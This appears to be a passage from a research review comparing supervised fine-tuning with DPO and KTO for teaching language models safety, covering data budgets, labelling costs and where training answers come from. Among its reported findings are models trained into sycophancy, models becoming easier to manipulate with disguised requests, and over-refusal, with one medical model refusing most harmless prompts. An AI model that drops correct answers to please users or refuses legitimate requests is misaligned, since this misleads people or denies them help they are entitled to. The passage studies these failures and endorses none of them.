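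The main experiments used DPO on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The researchers repeated part of the work with KTO and with smaller models, down to 1 billion parameters. They trained and tested a separate model for each of four tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school mathematics problems.

When the data budget was below about 1,000 examples, using all of it for SFT worked best. As the budget grew, the best mixes contained a larger share of preference pairs. KTO followed a similar pattern to DPO, which suggests the kind of data mattered more than the choice between these two losses. In mathematics, however, even the best mix was only modestly better than SFT alone.

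On three of the tasks (all but instruction following), 5,000 examples with a quarter for SFT did as well as 20,000 with three quarters for SFT. The smaller set contained 1,250 answers and 3,750 pairs, and the larger one contained 15,000 answers and 5,000 pairs. The extra 13,750 answers and 1,250 pairs brought no clear benefit, so a developer can often stop collecting SFT answers early. The result doesn't show that one pair is worth several answers, because the larger set had more of both.

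*Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) used DPO, KTO and two related methods to train a Mistral-7B model that had already gone through SFT. It tested up to 63,000 general preference pairs, but all four methods scored best on MT-Bench with only 1,000 to 10,000. The result is now mostly of historical interest because it comes from one model and one general-purpose data set. It doesn't contradict the later experiments, which used pairs made for each task and stopped at 20,000 examples.

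### Small data sets on an instruction-tuned model

Raghavendra and colleagues started from base models, but SFT's advantage on very small data sets has also appeared in a model that already follows instructions, the kind many developers start from. In *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*, Liang, Orel and colleagues (2026) trained such models to give advice that suits local customs in 22 Arab countries. With 10 to 100 examples, SFT improved Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct more than DPO did on multiple-choice questions about these customs. Both methods beat the original model but scored lower than they did with all the data.

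They also trained the same model with DPO and KTO on 30 pairs per country, a few per cent of the full set of 31,060. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5 for cultural fit, general quality and language. Before this training, the model averaged 3.69 in English and 3.98 in Arabic.

| Training | English, sample | English, full set | Arabic, sample | Arabic, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.20 | 4.41 | 4.03 | 4.02 |
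| KTO | 4.28 | 4.55 | 3.88 | 4.38 |

In English, the sample gave both methods about 70% of the improvement from the full set. In Arabic, DPO barely improved the model with either amount, while KTO improved it with the full set and made it slightly worse with the sample. KTO's Arabic result fits Ethayarajh and colleagues' expectation that KTO would need more examples to make up for its weaker signal. But these results come from one model, and giving cultural advice is a different problem from refusing to help with a crime.

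### The cold start

When Raghavendra and colleagues skipped SFT and ran DPO directly on a base model, small models improved little or not at all on any task. Larger ones eventually improved at summarising and following instructions, but only modestly at mathematics. The researchers call this the cold-start problem.

To see how much SFT helps DPO and KTO, researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B a fixed budget of 10,000 examples and set aside 1,000, 100 or none of them for SFT. Both methods benefited from SFT. In mathematics, using less than 10% of the budget for SFT improved results by 15% to 20%. Instruction following improved more gradually.

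They also read 50 answers to mathematics problems from each version of the model. The base model often gave an answer with no working, even when the prompt asked for numbered steps. After DPO on 10,000 pairs, it wrote more steps but not in the required format, and it tended to ramble. One answer repeated the same line until it ended. Its answers averaged 568 characters, compared with 457 in the training data. After SFT on 1,000 answers and then DPO on 9,000 pairs, the model's answers averaged 446 characters and followed the format.

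Raghavendra and colleagues think this happens because DPO penalises the model for moving away from its reference, and the base model is a poor reference for step-by-step solutions. Lowering beta, which weakens the penalty, helped only slightly in mathematics.

How the mathematics pairs were made probably contributed to the cold start too. The answers came from a copy of Llama-3.1-8B that had already gone through SFT on 1,000 solutions, so both answers in a pair would usually have followed the format. DPO learns from the difference between two answers, so it learns little about a feature they share, while SFT can learn the format from any single solution. The pairs also suited the version with 1,000 SFT answers particularly well, because it closely resembled the model that wrote them. The cold start may therefore be milder with other data.

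### Would refusals follow the same pattern?

The helpfulness task comes closest to safety. Its test prompts came from Anthropic's conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and GPT-4o judged answers on whether they were useful and avoided harmful language. But the training data came from general ratings of answer quality, and a win rate doesn't show how often a model helps with a dangerous request.

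SFT's advantage below 1,000 examples should carry over to refusals, and may be larger there. Nearly all refusals begin in one of a few ways, and in earlier SFT studies a few hundred examples removed most of the harm in responses to plain requests. A developer who only wants the model to refuse such requests could finish with fewer examples than it takes for preference pairs to become worthwhile.

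There is less reason to spend most of a larger data budget on preference pairs for safety than for summarization or mathematics. Scores on those two tasks still had room to improve at 20,000 examples, whereas SFT brings the harmful response rate on plain requests close to zero with far less data. Additional pairs would therefore have to improve results on disguised requests or reduce over-refusal, and Raghavendra and colleagues measured neither.

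The cold start should be less severe when each pair contrasts a refusal with a harmful answer. The two answers differ in the behaviour that the developer wants to change, so DPO gets a direct signal from the first pair. Pairs of two refusals have the same weakness as the mathematics pairs, and Razin and colleagues showed that training on them can even make a model refuse less often. A few hundred SFT refusals before preference training still seem a sensible precaution for a base model that rarely refuses, but they matter less for a model that already refuses harmful requests.

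### What the examples cost

Comparing data needs by number of examples ignores the difference in cost between an SFT answer and a preference pair. Raghavendra and colleagues spent $0.0023 on each mathematics solution generated by GPT-4o and $0.0011 on each preference judgement. For human work, they cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 per written answer and a reported cost of $0.67 per judgement. They describe the ratio of human writing cost to judgement cost as between 2:1 and 1:1, but these figures put it between about 1.5:1 and 0.75:1, so at the low end a judgement costs more than an answer.

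Suppose a developer can reach the same harmful response rate with either 600 SFT answers or 1,000 preference pairs. The 600 matches what Bianchi and colleagues suggest for 20,000 training examples, and the 1,000 is invented.

| Who does the work | Price per answer | Price per judgement | 600 answers | 1,000 judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $0.0023 | $0.0011 | $1.38 | $1.10 |
| People, lower estimate | $0.50 | $0.67 | $300 | $670 |
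| People, higher estimate | $1.00 | $0.67 | $600 | $670 |

DPO costs less than SFT when GPT-4o writes the answers and judges the pairs, but more when people do, although each method uses the same number of examples in every row. DPO is cheaper when the number of pairs it needs per SFT answer is lower than the price of an answer divided by the price of a judgement. Here it needs 1.67 pairs per answer, which is below the price ratio for GPT-4o (2.09) but above both ratios for people (0.75 and 1.49).

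The price of a judgement also excludes the cost of producing the two answers. A deployed chatbot can produce them for almost nothing, but Raghavendra and colleagues first had to train a model on 1,000 solutions. A similar set of 1,000 answers at $0.0023 each would add $2.30 to DPO's $1.10 and make SFT cheaper in all three rows.

Refusals could shift prices further in favour of SFT. At the GPT-4o rate the researchers quote, $2.50 per million tokens, $0.0023 buys 920 tokens. A short prompt and a refusal might take 150 tokens, or about $0.0004, while a judge still has to read both answers in a pair. Raghavendra and colleagues simulated price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5 on mathematics and instruction following. They found that it was usually best to spend most of the money on preference data after some initial SFT. The exceptions were small budgets and cases where an answer costs much less than a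 judgement. Model-written refusals may meet both conditions.

With synthetic data, however, costs are so low that the choice of method hardly matters. Generating 20,000 answers at GPT-4o's price cost $46, and training on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a rented processor at $1.75. Having people write the same 20,000 answers would cost $10,000 to $20,000. Data efficiency therefore saves a substantial amount mainly when people write or judge the answers, for example in a language that models handle badly.

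### Learning from harmful answers alone

Harmful answers can cost even less than refusals, because an unsafe model can generate them for free. In *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2025) trained base models on 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca and between 100 and 1,000 harmful answers, with no refusals to the harmful prompts. They got the harmful answers by fine-tuning the same base model on Alpaca, giving it harmful prompts and keeping the answers that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged.

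The method uses the ordinary SFT loss for the Alpaca answers and a penalty for the harmful ones. Each token has an embedding, a vector that roughly represents its meaning, which the researchers scale to length 1. At each position in a harmful answer, where h is the harmful answer's next token, e(w) is the embedding of token w and p(w) is the probability the model gives it, they add

−λ · ‖e(h) − Σ p(w) e(w)‖²

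to the loss. The sum is the average embedding of the model's predictions, so training moves that average away from the harmful token. The weight λ sets how strongly.

Suppose the next word of a burglary guide is "lock", and the invented embeddings are (1, 0) for "lock", (0.8, 0.6) for "latch" and (0, 1) for "sorry". If the model moves all its probability from "lock" to "latch", the squared distance from "lock" rises from 0 to 0.4. If it moves all its probability to "sorry" instead, the distance rises to 2, so the loss falls five times as far. A penalty on the probability of "lock" alone would fall by the same amount in both cases. The squared distance can't exceed 4, so making the harmful answer ever less likely can't lower the loss indefinitely.

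Lu and colleagues compared this with SFT on safe answers to the same harmful prompts, following Bianchi and colleagues' approach. The table shows how many answers to 518 harmful test prompts OpenAI's moderation tool flagged. The results for the two Llama models from 2023 come from the published paper, and those for Mistral and Llama-3.1 come from the appendix of the earlier preprint, Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024).

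| Model | Safety data | 100 examples | 300 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Safe answers | 80 | 50 | 27 | 14 |
| | Harmful answers | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama-13B | Safe answers | 75 | 16 | 9 | 5 |
| | Harmful answers | 6 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Mistral-7B | Safe answers | 78 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| | Harmful answers | 5 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Safe answers | 88 | 27 | 9 | 1 |
| | Harmful answers | 10 | 8 | 9 | 4 |

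With 100 examples, SFT on safe answers left 14% to 17% of answers harmful, compared with 1% to 2% for the penalty. Most of SFT's failures were on one set of prompts asking for hateful text. On Mistral and Llama-3.1, the gap had closed by 500 examples. A developer who can collect 500 safe answers for a model like these therefore gains little from the penalty, at least on plain requests.

The comparison gave both methods the same prompts and the same number of examples, but it favoured the penalty in two ways. First, the moderation tool that scored the results had also selected the harmful training answers, so the penalty trained the models to avoid the kind of text the tool flags. Second, Lu and colleagues searched for a new λ at each data size. For Llama-7B, they used 0.83 with 1,000 harmful answers and 9 with 100, so each answer had about 11 times as much influence when it came up in training,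 which roughly made up for having a tenth of the data.

They describe no such adjustment for the safe answers, whose share of the training shrank, so part of the advantage at 100 examples may come from the extra weight. Repeating each of the 100 safe answers ten times would have been a fairer test. The search for λ also takes additional training runs, which a count of examples doesn't include.

Deliberate attacks require more data. The preprint also reports how often attacks succeeded after each kind of training:

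| Safety examples | Trained on harmful answers | Trained on safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 69.6% |
| 300 | 34.8% | 73.3% |
| 500 | 26.1% | 63.0% |
| 1,000 | 19.6% | 60.0% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of only about 46 prompts, so the difference in the first row amounts to three prompts. One hundred harmful answers were enough to make the models refuse plain requests but gave little protection against attacks. With 1,000, the penalty did much better than SFT, which hardly improved as the data grew. So the number of examples a method needs can change by a factor of ten or more depending on the test.

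### KTO on the same harmful answers

KTO can use these records directly, with the harmful answers labelled undesirable and the Alpaca answers desirable. This experiment tested whether KTO can learn from a bad answer without a good answer to the same prompt, which the Singlish study did not test. Lu and colleagues set KTO's weights as Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend, but KTO did not make any of the four models nearly as safe as the penalty did.

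General quality also fell. On AlpacaEval, a judge model preferred the KTO-trained Llama-7B's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 35.5% of the time, compared with 57.4% with the penalty and 56.1% after SFT on Alpaca alone. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 61.5% after KTO, 73.4% with the penalty and 72.1% after SFT alone.

Lu and colleagues attribute KTO's poor result to its reference model, a base model that had not been fine-tuned, which they consider too low a standard. This looks like another cold start, because KTO had to learn both to follow instructions and to avoid harm from labels alone, whereas the penalty method kept ordinary SFT for the 20,000 Alpaca answers. In the original KTO experiments, Llama-13B did no worse without SFT, but those labels came from pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts. Running KTO after SFT on Alpaca would show whether it can learn from unmatched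 harmful answers once the model follows instructions. Without that test, the result is evidence against using KTO this way on a base model, but not much evidence about using it after SFT.

### Fewer examples did not mean less over-refusal

Many researchers blame over-refusal on the refusals in the training data. The penalty method uses no refusals for its harmful prompts, so Lu and colleagues expected it might avoid the problem. They tested the models on XSTest at several points during training and plotted over-refusal against safety. Early in training, the models were not yet very safe and rarely refused harmless prompts, but over-refusal rose as they became safer. Models trained on harmful answers and models trained on safe ones followed the same curve.

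The researchers conclude that refusals in the training data do not cause over-refusal. Their experiment shows that over-refusal can develop without them, but this doesn't rule them out as a cause. Si and colleagues greatly reduced over-refusal by changing only the wording of the safety answers, so the content of refusals can matter. The shared curve means that reaching a given level of safety with a tenth of the examples resulted in no less over-refusal.

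Lu and colleagues then tried to fix the problem with more data. They used another model, Mixtral, to write and answer 3,335 harmless prompts containing the same alarming words as the harmful ones, and added these to the training set for Llama-7B. The model became less safe. When they raised λ to compensate, Llama-7B began to answer in languages other than English.

They attribute the damage to training on text written by a model. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since GPT-3.5 wrote the safe answers in Bianchi and colleagues' study without similar effects. The new data contained thousands of helpful answers to prompts with alarming words but no refusals, so the model was penalized for harmful text without being shown how to refuse. If the penalty pushes the model hard enough away from English words about burglary, switching to another language may lower the loss as well as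 an apology does. Adding even a few refusals to the data would test this explanation.

### DPO with a few thousand toxicity pairs

*Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and KTO on toxic language, using GPT-2 Medium and the same collection of toxic and harmless continuations as Lee and colleagues. With 2,000 pairs, DPO reduced the average toxicity score from 48% to about 36%, and KTO reduced it to 41%.

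Two thousand pairs were probably too few for DPO to reach its full effect. Training on them reduced toxicity by about 24%, whereas Lee and colleagues reduced it by 54% in the same model, and their training stopped improving after about 6,000 pairs. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different toxicity scorers, but the gap is large. Reducing toxic language in a small base model therefore took thousands of pairs, compared with the hundreds of SFT examples that teach a larger model to refuse. The tasks differ too much for this to rank the two methods, because a model can learn to refuse by changing a few opening words but has to avoid toxic words throughout when it continues someone else's sentence.

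Uppaal and colleagues focused on an alternative that needs no training. For each pair, they subtract the model's internal vector for the harmless text from its vector for the toxic text. They remove the component associated with common words, find the few directions that explain most of the remaining differences, and delete those directions from the weights in the upper half of the network. With 500 pairs, this reduced toxicity to 27%. As few as 50 pairs reduced it substantially, and DPO needed far more to match that. The edit made the model's text slightly less fluent.

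One possible explanation for DPO's greater need for data is that its first training step averages over the pairs. Each pair contains a signal about toxicity and a lot of noise from its particular topic, and the noise cancels out only when there are many pairs. Consistent with this, the first DPO step aligned more closely with the toxic directions as the number of pairs rose from 8 to 32 to 128. The editing method instead looks directly for what the differences within the pairs have in common.

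The edit also worked almost as well when half of the labels were wrong, while DPO did not. Swapping the two texts in a pair turns a difference d into −d, which lies along the same line, so the method finds the same directions. This tolerance would be a problem for refusals. If the pairs consist of refusals and burglary guides, the direction that separates them represents both the model's tendency to refuse and its tendency to comply, and deleting it could weaken both. The small data requirement applies to toxic language, where a developer can acceptably remove one side of the contrast altogether.

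## Where the training answers come from

Two sets of 1,000 preference pairs on the same prompts can have very different effects, depending on where the answers came from. A developer can sample answers from the model being trained, called on-policy answers, or use answers from people and other models. Answers from people and other models are often better. But DPO learns from the difference between the two answers in a pair, and answers from different sources differ in much more than safety, so the model can also learn those unrelated differences.

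### How style gives the label away

Suppose GPT-4o writes the chosen answer to the burglary prompt and the model in training writes the rejected one:

- Chosen: "**I can't help with that.** If you're locked out of your own home, a licensed locksmith can assist."
- Rejected: "try the back door first, the lock there is usually weaker"

The chosen answer is safe, but it also has bold type, capital letters and full sentences. If the same two authors wrote all the other pairs, a model can rank every pair correctly by layout and tone alone.

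Suppose ten tokens in each answer reflect its author's style, and training doubles the probability of each of those tokens in the chosen answer and halves it in the rejected one. With beta at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × 20 × ln 2, or 1.39, and the pair's weight falls from 0.50 to 0.20. With 50 such tokens in each answer, the weight would fall to 0.001, and the pair would have almost no further influence, although the model may have learned nothing about burglary. It could still answer the prompt with a neat guide under bold headings. The data contains no guide in that style, so training never directly lowers the probability of one.

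Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for how well a single trait predicts the label when the same two models write every pair:

accuracy = ½ + ½ · |share of chosen answers with the trait − share of rejected answers with it|

If 90% of GPT-4o's answers and 10% of the model's use bold type, bold type alone identifies the chosen answer 90% of the time. If 95% of GPT-4o's answers are safe and 60% of the model's are, safety identifies it only 67.5% of the time. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because the rates of bold type and safe answers stay the same for both models.

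DPO also tends to exaggerate the differences it learns. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove that if the chosen and rejected answers are independent draws from two distributions, the loss is lowest for the model

p(y | x) ∝ p_ref(y | x) · [p_chosen(y | x) / p_rejected(y | x)]^(1/β)

Suppose the model in training apologises in 20% of its answers and GPT-4o in 40%. The ratio in brackets is 2 for answers with an apology and 0.75 for the rest. With beta at 1, the optimal model apologises 40% of the time, like GPT-4o. With beta at 0.1, it apologises 99.98% of the time. The same formula would amplify GPT-4o's greater tendency to refuse harmful requests, which is what a developer wants. But real training stops far short of this optimum, so the result depends on which differences the model learns first.

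### Seven ways to make 10,000 pairs

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much the source of the answers affects safety. They trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with SFT, each on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples, and then with DPO on 10,000 pairs. They repeated the DPO step with answers from different sources, keeping the same prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4o scored the trained models' answers to 100 harmful requests from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. The table gives harmful response rates.

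| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mean of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred answer from the data set | Model's own | 64% | 56% | 68% | 57% |
| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 56% | 52% | 66% | 54% |
| A larger open model's | Model's own | 50% | 62% | 68% | 55% |
| Best from a pool of 6 models | Worst from the pool | 26% | 17% | 40% | 28% |
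| Best from a pool of 11 models | Worst from the pool | 30% | 5% | 39% | 22% |
| Human-preferred answer from the data set | Its original partner | 27% | 25% | 41% | 26% |
| Model's own best | Model's own worst | 16% | 3% | 29% | 14% |

Models trained entirely on their own answers were the safest in all six cases. The source of the answers hardly mattered for general ability. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with general prompts, each model's average on five standard tests varied by at most two points.

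The gap between 54% and 14% comes partly from how the preferred and rejected answers were chosen, not only from who wrote them. In the first three rows, the model's own answer was always rejected without being judged, even if it was a good refusal, so training could weaken safe behaviour that SFT had just taught. In the last row, a reward model picked the best and worst of several answers. The same kind of reward model also labelled the two pools, so those rows are a better test of authorship, and in them the advantage of on-policy answers shrinks to 8 to 14 points. With 100 test prompts, a gap of a few points on any single model could be chance.

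The two rows with human-preferred answers have the same chosen answers but different rejected ones. Replacing each original rejected answer with the model's own raised the average harm rate from 26% to 57%, although Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of rejected answers often matters little.

Wang and colleagues describe a version in which the reward model chooses between GPT-4o's answer and the model's own, but their full results don't include it. Those results would help separate the effect of bad labels from the effect of pairing answers written by different models. They also give no rates for the models before DPO, so it's unclear whether the GPT-4o pairs made the models more harmful or merely failed to make them safer.

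### Evidence that the models learned surface cues

The DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few training steps on the pairs with GPT-4o's answers, but declined slowly on the pairs of the model's own answers. A linear classifier also separated GPT-4o's answers from the model's with almost no overlap, while its scores for the model's own best and worst answers overlapped considerably. Across all the models and data sets, harm was lowest when the chosen and rejected answers were moderately easy to separate. Wang and colleagues suggest that very similar answers carry too weak a signal about safety, and that very different ones let the model learn a shortcut instead.

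They then tried to remove the shortcut from the pairs that combined a human-preferred answer with one of the model's own. The harmful response rate was 51% at first. It was 49% after they matched the average lengths of the two kinds of answer, 60% after they deleted stray formatting, and 53% after they kept only pairs whose answers were equally relevant to the prompt.

So none of the obvious cues explains the failure. The experiments show that the answers' authors were easy to tell apart and that the loss fell without a matching gain in safety, but they don't identify what the models learned instead. Training may have caused some of the harm by making the models' own refusals less likely, much as in likelihood displacement.

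In the Singlish study, different models wrote the refusals and the undesirable answers, so models trained with either DPO or KTO could have learned to tell the answers apart by author. A developer can weaken this cue by using the same author for both answers, as Qin and colleagues did in their multilingual comparison.

### When a stronger author helped

*More is Less* seems to conflict with *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, in which Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) improved models using pairs of answers, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. They propose that a pair can improve a model even if both answers are worse than the model's own, as long as one is better than the other.

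The first demonstration used a trivial trait, the number of bold sections in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B initially averaged 5.9 sections per answer. SFT on answers with three sections lowered the average to 4.4, because the model copied them. DPO on pairs that preferred three sections to two raised it to 81.1, and the model made nearly every word a heading. It had learned from the pairs to write more sections, and it went far beyond the three in the preferred answers.

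The same approach also improved general ability. Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had already gone through SFT, was trained with Qwen-2.5-3B's answers as chosen and Qwen-2.5-1.5B's as rejected, with no judge. Its average score on 11 tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4. The model's original preference data, which relied on much larger models and about $10,000 of labelling by GPT-4o, raised the score to 63.0.

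All versions still refused about 96% of plain unsafe requests, but most became easier to manipulate with disguised ones. The next table gives scores for resistance to such attacks, averaged over three tests. The starting model scored 90.1, and training on the original preference data lowered this to 79.1.

| Chosen and rejected authors | Chosen author's score | Rejected author's score | Trained model's score |
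|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 80.5 | 74.4 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 71.1 | 66.8 | 89.2 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 57.6 | 71.1 | 74.7 |

Resistance to attack fell most with the pair in which the model that wrote the chosen answers was easier to attack than the one that wrote the rejected answers. Geng and colleagues suspect that the trained model learned this difference too. That can't be the whole explanation, because resistance also fell with the Llama pair, where the chosen answers came from the more robust model. The researchers think the prompts, which were the same in all these data sets, may have exposed too few useful differences in safety.

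Both studies found that training on answers from other models could preserve or improve general ability without making a model safer, so they conflict less than they appear to. They also built their pairs differently. In delta learning, two related outside models usually wrote the answers, so training did not systematically penalise the student model's own writing.

Work on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, supports the idea that a trained model picks up the difference between the models that wrote the chosen and rejected answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model dropped a correct answer when a user objected. OLMo-3-7B did so about 12% of the time after SFT. DPO raised this to 35% when Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answers and the much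 less sycophantic Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. Swapping the labels lowered it to 0.6%. The pairs contained no obvious examples of sycophancy.

KTO and five other preference losses raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did, while SFT on the chosen answers raised it less than half as much as DPO. The full effect required at least 75,000 pairs, so a safety set of a few thousand would probably pass on less of an unintended trait. A developer who borrows answers should still choose authors that differ in safety but as little as possible in other ways.

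A fixed pair of authors can fail to improve even general ability. When Curci and colleagues rebuilt the preference data for OLMo2-1B with several such pairs, the model's average score fell by 0.1 points, whereas the original data, which came from many models and a judge, raised it by 4.8. A classifier that saw only formatting could perfectly separate one pair's mathematics answers. Mixing nine authors, still without a judge, gave better averages than fixed pairs in three of four models. Curci and colleagues did not test safety, but *More is Less* had a similar result, with pools of authors doing much better than GPT-4o against the model's own answers.

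### Five cycles of a model's own answers

If a model learns best from its own answers, a developer can repeat the process by sampling answers, labeling them, training on them, and sampling again from the improved model. Nghiem, Panda and colleagues (2025) ran five such cycles on four models in *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment*. Their prompts came from CARES, a set of synthetic medical requests that range from harmless to severely harmful.

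In each cycle, the model answered about 8,200 prompts, and a judge classified each answer as a direct answer, a cautious answer or a refusal. In the main experiments, the model judged its own answers. Each answer then received a safety score. Refusals scored 1 on any harmful prompt and 0 on any harmless one, while direct answers scored 1 only on harmless prompts. Cautious answers to harmful prompts scored 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on the prompt's severity. Answers that scored 1 became desirable examples for KTO, and all others became undesirable examples.

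KTO could therefore use nearly every answer. DPO needed each answer paired with one showing the opposite behaviour, so the researchers asked the original, untrained model to write the second answer. They discarded the pair if the judge found that the new answer lacked the requested behaviour, which typically left DPO with a fraction of the data. They always used the original model because the trained one increasingly refused to write harmful answers.

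After the first cycle, the two answers in a pair came from different sources. But either source could supply the chosen answer, so the source was a less reliable cue to which answer was chosen than in the GPT-4o pairs.

The researchers trained with KTO, then ran DPO on the result, and kept the version with the better balance of safety and helpfulness. The table shows that version's safety score, followed by its rate of wrongful refusals, both according to GPT-4o-mini. Cautious answers to harmless prompts also count as wrongful refusals.

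| Model | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 | Cycle 4 | Cycle 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 0.67, 19% | 0.65, 11% | 0.67, 7% | 0.76, 12% | 0.81, 22% |
| Llama-8B | 0.70, 19% | 0.72, 19% | 0.73, 17% | 0.75, 25% | 0.74, 28% |
| Meditron-8B | 0.78, 81% | 0.78, 78% | 0.82, 55% | 0.82, 57% | 0.82, 53% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.59, 17% | 0.62, 14% | 0.59, 17% | 0.62, 22% | 0.62, 18% |

Before training, the safety scores on a separate test set were between 0.56 and 0.63. Llama-3B kept improving until the last cycle, but the other three models gained little after the second or third. The improvement of up to 42% reported in the abstract is Meditron's rise from 0.57 to 0.81 on the test set after one cycle. Meditron's wrongful refusals rose from 17% to 79% at the same time. Because about 78% of the prompts in CARES are harmful, a model that refused everything would score about 0.78, so most of Meditron's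 gain could have come from indiscriminate refusal.

Nghiem and colleagues say that KTO generally outperformed DPO, and attribute this to KTO's larger and steadier supply of data. Their selection results are less clear. Under self-evaluation, the DPO version advanced in 13 of the 20 cycles, though often by a tiny margin. That version had already been trained with KTO, so these results show only whether DPO added anything to KTO.

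The choice of judge made a larger difference. By Mistral's own judgements, its wrongful refusal rate was 0% in the last cycle, but GPT-4o-mini measured it at 18%. When the judge was a version of Llama-3B trained to imitate GPT-4o-mini's labels, Mistral's safety score reached 0.80 instead of 0.62, but its wrongful refusal rate also rose to 33%.

### What on-policy answers cost

Counting only prompts or training pairs leaves out most of the work in such a project. Over five cycles, each healthcare model wrote about 41,000 answers for KTO, and a judge labelled them all. DPO required up to 41,000 more judged answers, and comparing the two versions in every cycle added another 10,000. A training set of about 8,200 prompts could therefore require 92,000 judged answers per model. At the prices that Raghavendra and colleagues quote for a preference judgement, judging them would cost about $100 with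 GPT-4o and about $62,000 with people.

A reward model can replace the judge, as in *More is Less*, but the pair count then leaves out some of the data needed. That paper's 10,000 on-policy pairs required several answers to each prompt, plus all the examples used to train the reward model.

Unsafe answers for training also become harder to collect as the model gets safer. A model that responds harmfully to half of harmful prompts produces about one unsafe answer in every two samples. At a harmful response rate of 2%, it produces about one in 50, so collecting 500 pairs of safe and unsafe answers would take roughly 25,000 samples.

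On-policy answers suit only one model at one stage of its training, while anyone can reuse a public set such as PKU-SafeRLHF. A fair measure of data efficiency would therefore count every answer a project samples and judges, and divide the count for public data among all the models that use it. By that measure, KTO has an advantage with on-policy data because it needs only one answer per prompt.

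Training a model on its own answers can still be worth the extra work. *CroCo* (2026), a study of general ability across languages, applied the same DPO procedure to one model using either its own answers or another model's. The other model's answers improved results by at most 1.7 points and often not at all, while the model's own answers gave better results in most settings. But *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) finds that the most useful kind of answer changes during training, so a developer may not need fresh samples in every round.

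### Borrowing answers for SFT

SFT has no rejected answers, so a model can't lower its loss by learning to distinguish the sources of preferred and rejected answers. This makes it simpler to train on safe answers from another model, but that model must be better than the one being trained. When Geng and colleagues used SFT to train Llama-3.1-8B on preferred answers from weaker models, its average score on eight tests fell from 63.9 to 56.1, whereas DPO on the full preference pairs raised it to 64.5. For a base model that seldom refuses anything, almost any assistant with safety training meets this requirement.

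The student model also learns its teacher's style of refusing. In the healthcare study, one trained Llama-8B refused a severely harmful request in one short sentence, while versions of Meditron and Mistral explained what was wrong with the request and offered other help. SFT on refusals from any one of these models would pass on its style, and perhaps its over-refusal. Lu and colleagues' method, which trains only on harmful answers, avoids copying a refusal style but still produced over-refusal. With SFT, a developer can read the teacher's refusals and rewrite them before training, as Si and colleagues did when they added reasons.

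## Supervised training first, preference training second

Developers can run SFT and preference training in sequence, so they seldom have to choose between them. They usually start with SFT on good answers, then run DPO or KTO on judged answers, and many recent models go through reinforcement learning after that. SFT can produce most of a model's refusals. The later stages may add more, depending on what their data rewards, but in several open models they reduced refusals.

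### What the second stage inherits

After safety SFT, the reference model for DPO or KTO already refuses harmful requests. Suppose a refusal's reward exceeds the burglary guide's by 1 and beta is 0.5. The optimal model under DPO then has e², or about 7.4, times the reference model's odds of refusing. A base model that refuses 1% of the time ends at 7%, while a model that SFT has brought to 90% ends at 98.5%. To reach 98.5%, the base model would need a KL divergence of about 4.5 from its reference, compared with 0.06 for the SFT model. SFT also removed the spike in KTO's KL estimate in the Singlish study, and a small share of SFT eased the cold start in mathematics.

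Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, made three attempts at DPO before any dedicated safety SFT, across two generations of a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. Each time, the model kept complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, a training metric reached 1.0 while the model's answers did not change. The paper calls this metric a margin, but DPO's margin has no upper limit, so it was probably the share of pairs ranked correctly. A model can rank every pair correctly and still comply with harmful requests. If training raises a refusal's probability from 0.1% to 1% and lowers a harmful guide's from 90% to 85%, the pair counts as ranked correctly, but the model will still usually write the guide.

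SFT on safe answers then worked, after three rounds of adjusting the data. On 218 harmful prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the final model's safety had a lower bound of 94.1%, above the upper bounds for four other Portuguese models.

These failures don't prove that DPO needs a safety SFT stage. In the study by Janiak and colleagues, DPO made LLaMA-7B much safer even though the earlier SFT used only ordinary instructions. The first of the three Brazilian attempts used preference pairs from an existing collection, with no answers from the model itself, so unsuitable data may partly explain its failure.

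### Adding DPO to a model that already refuses

Pant (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, trained OPT-350M, a very small Meta model, with SFT alone, DPO alone, and both in turn. All the training data came from Anthropic's conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Training | Harmless answers | Helpful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 22% |
| SFT | 48% | 56% |
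| DPO | 36% | 46% |
| SFT, then DPO | 44% | 66% |

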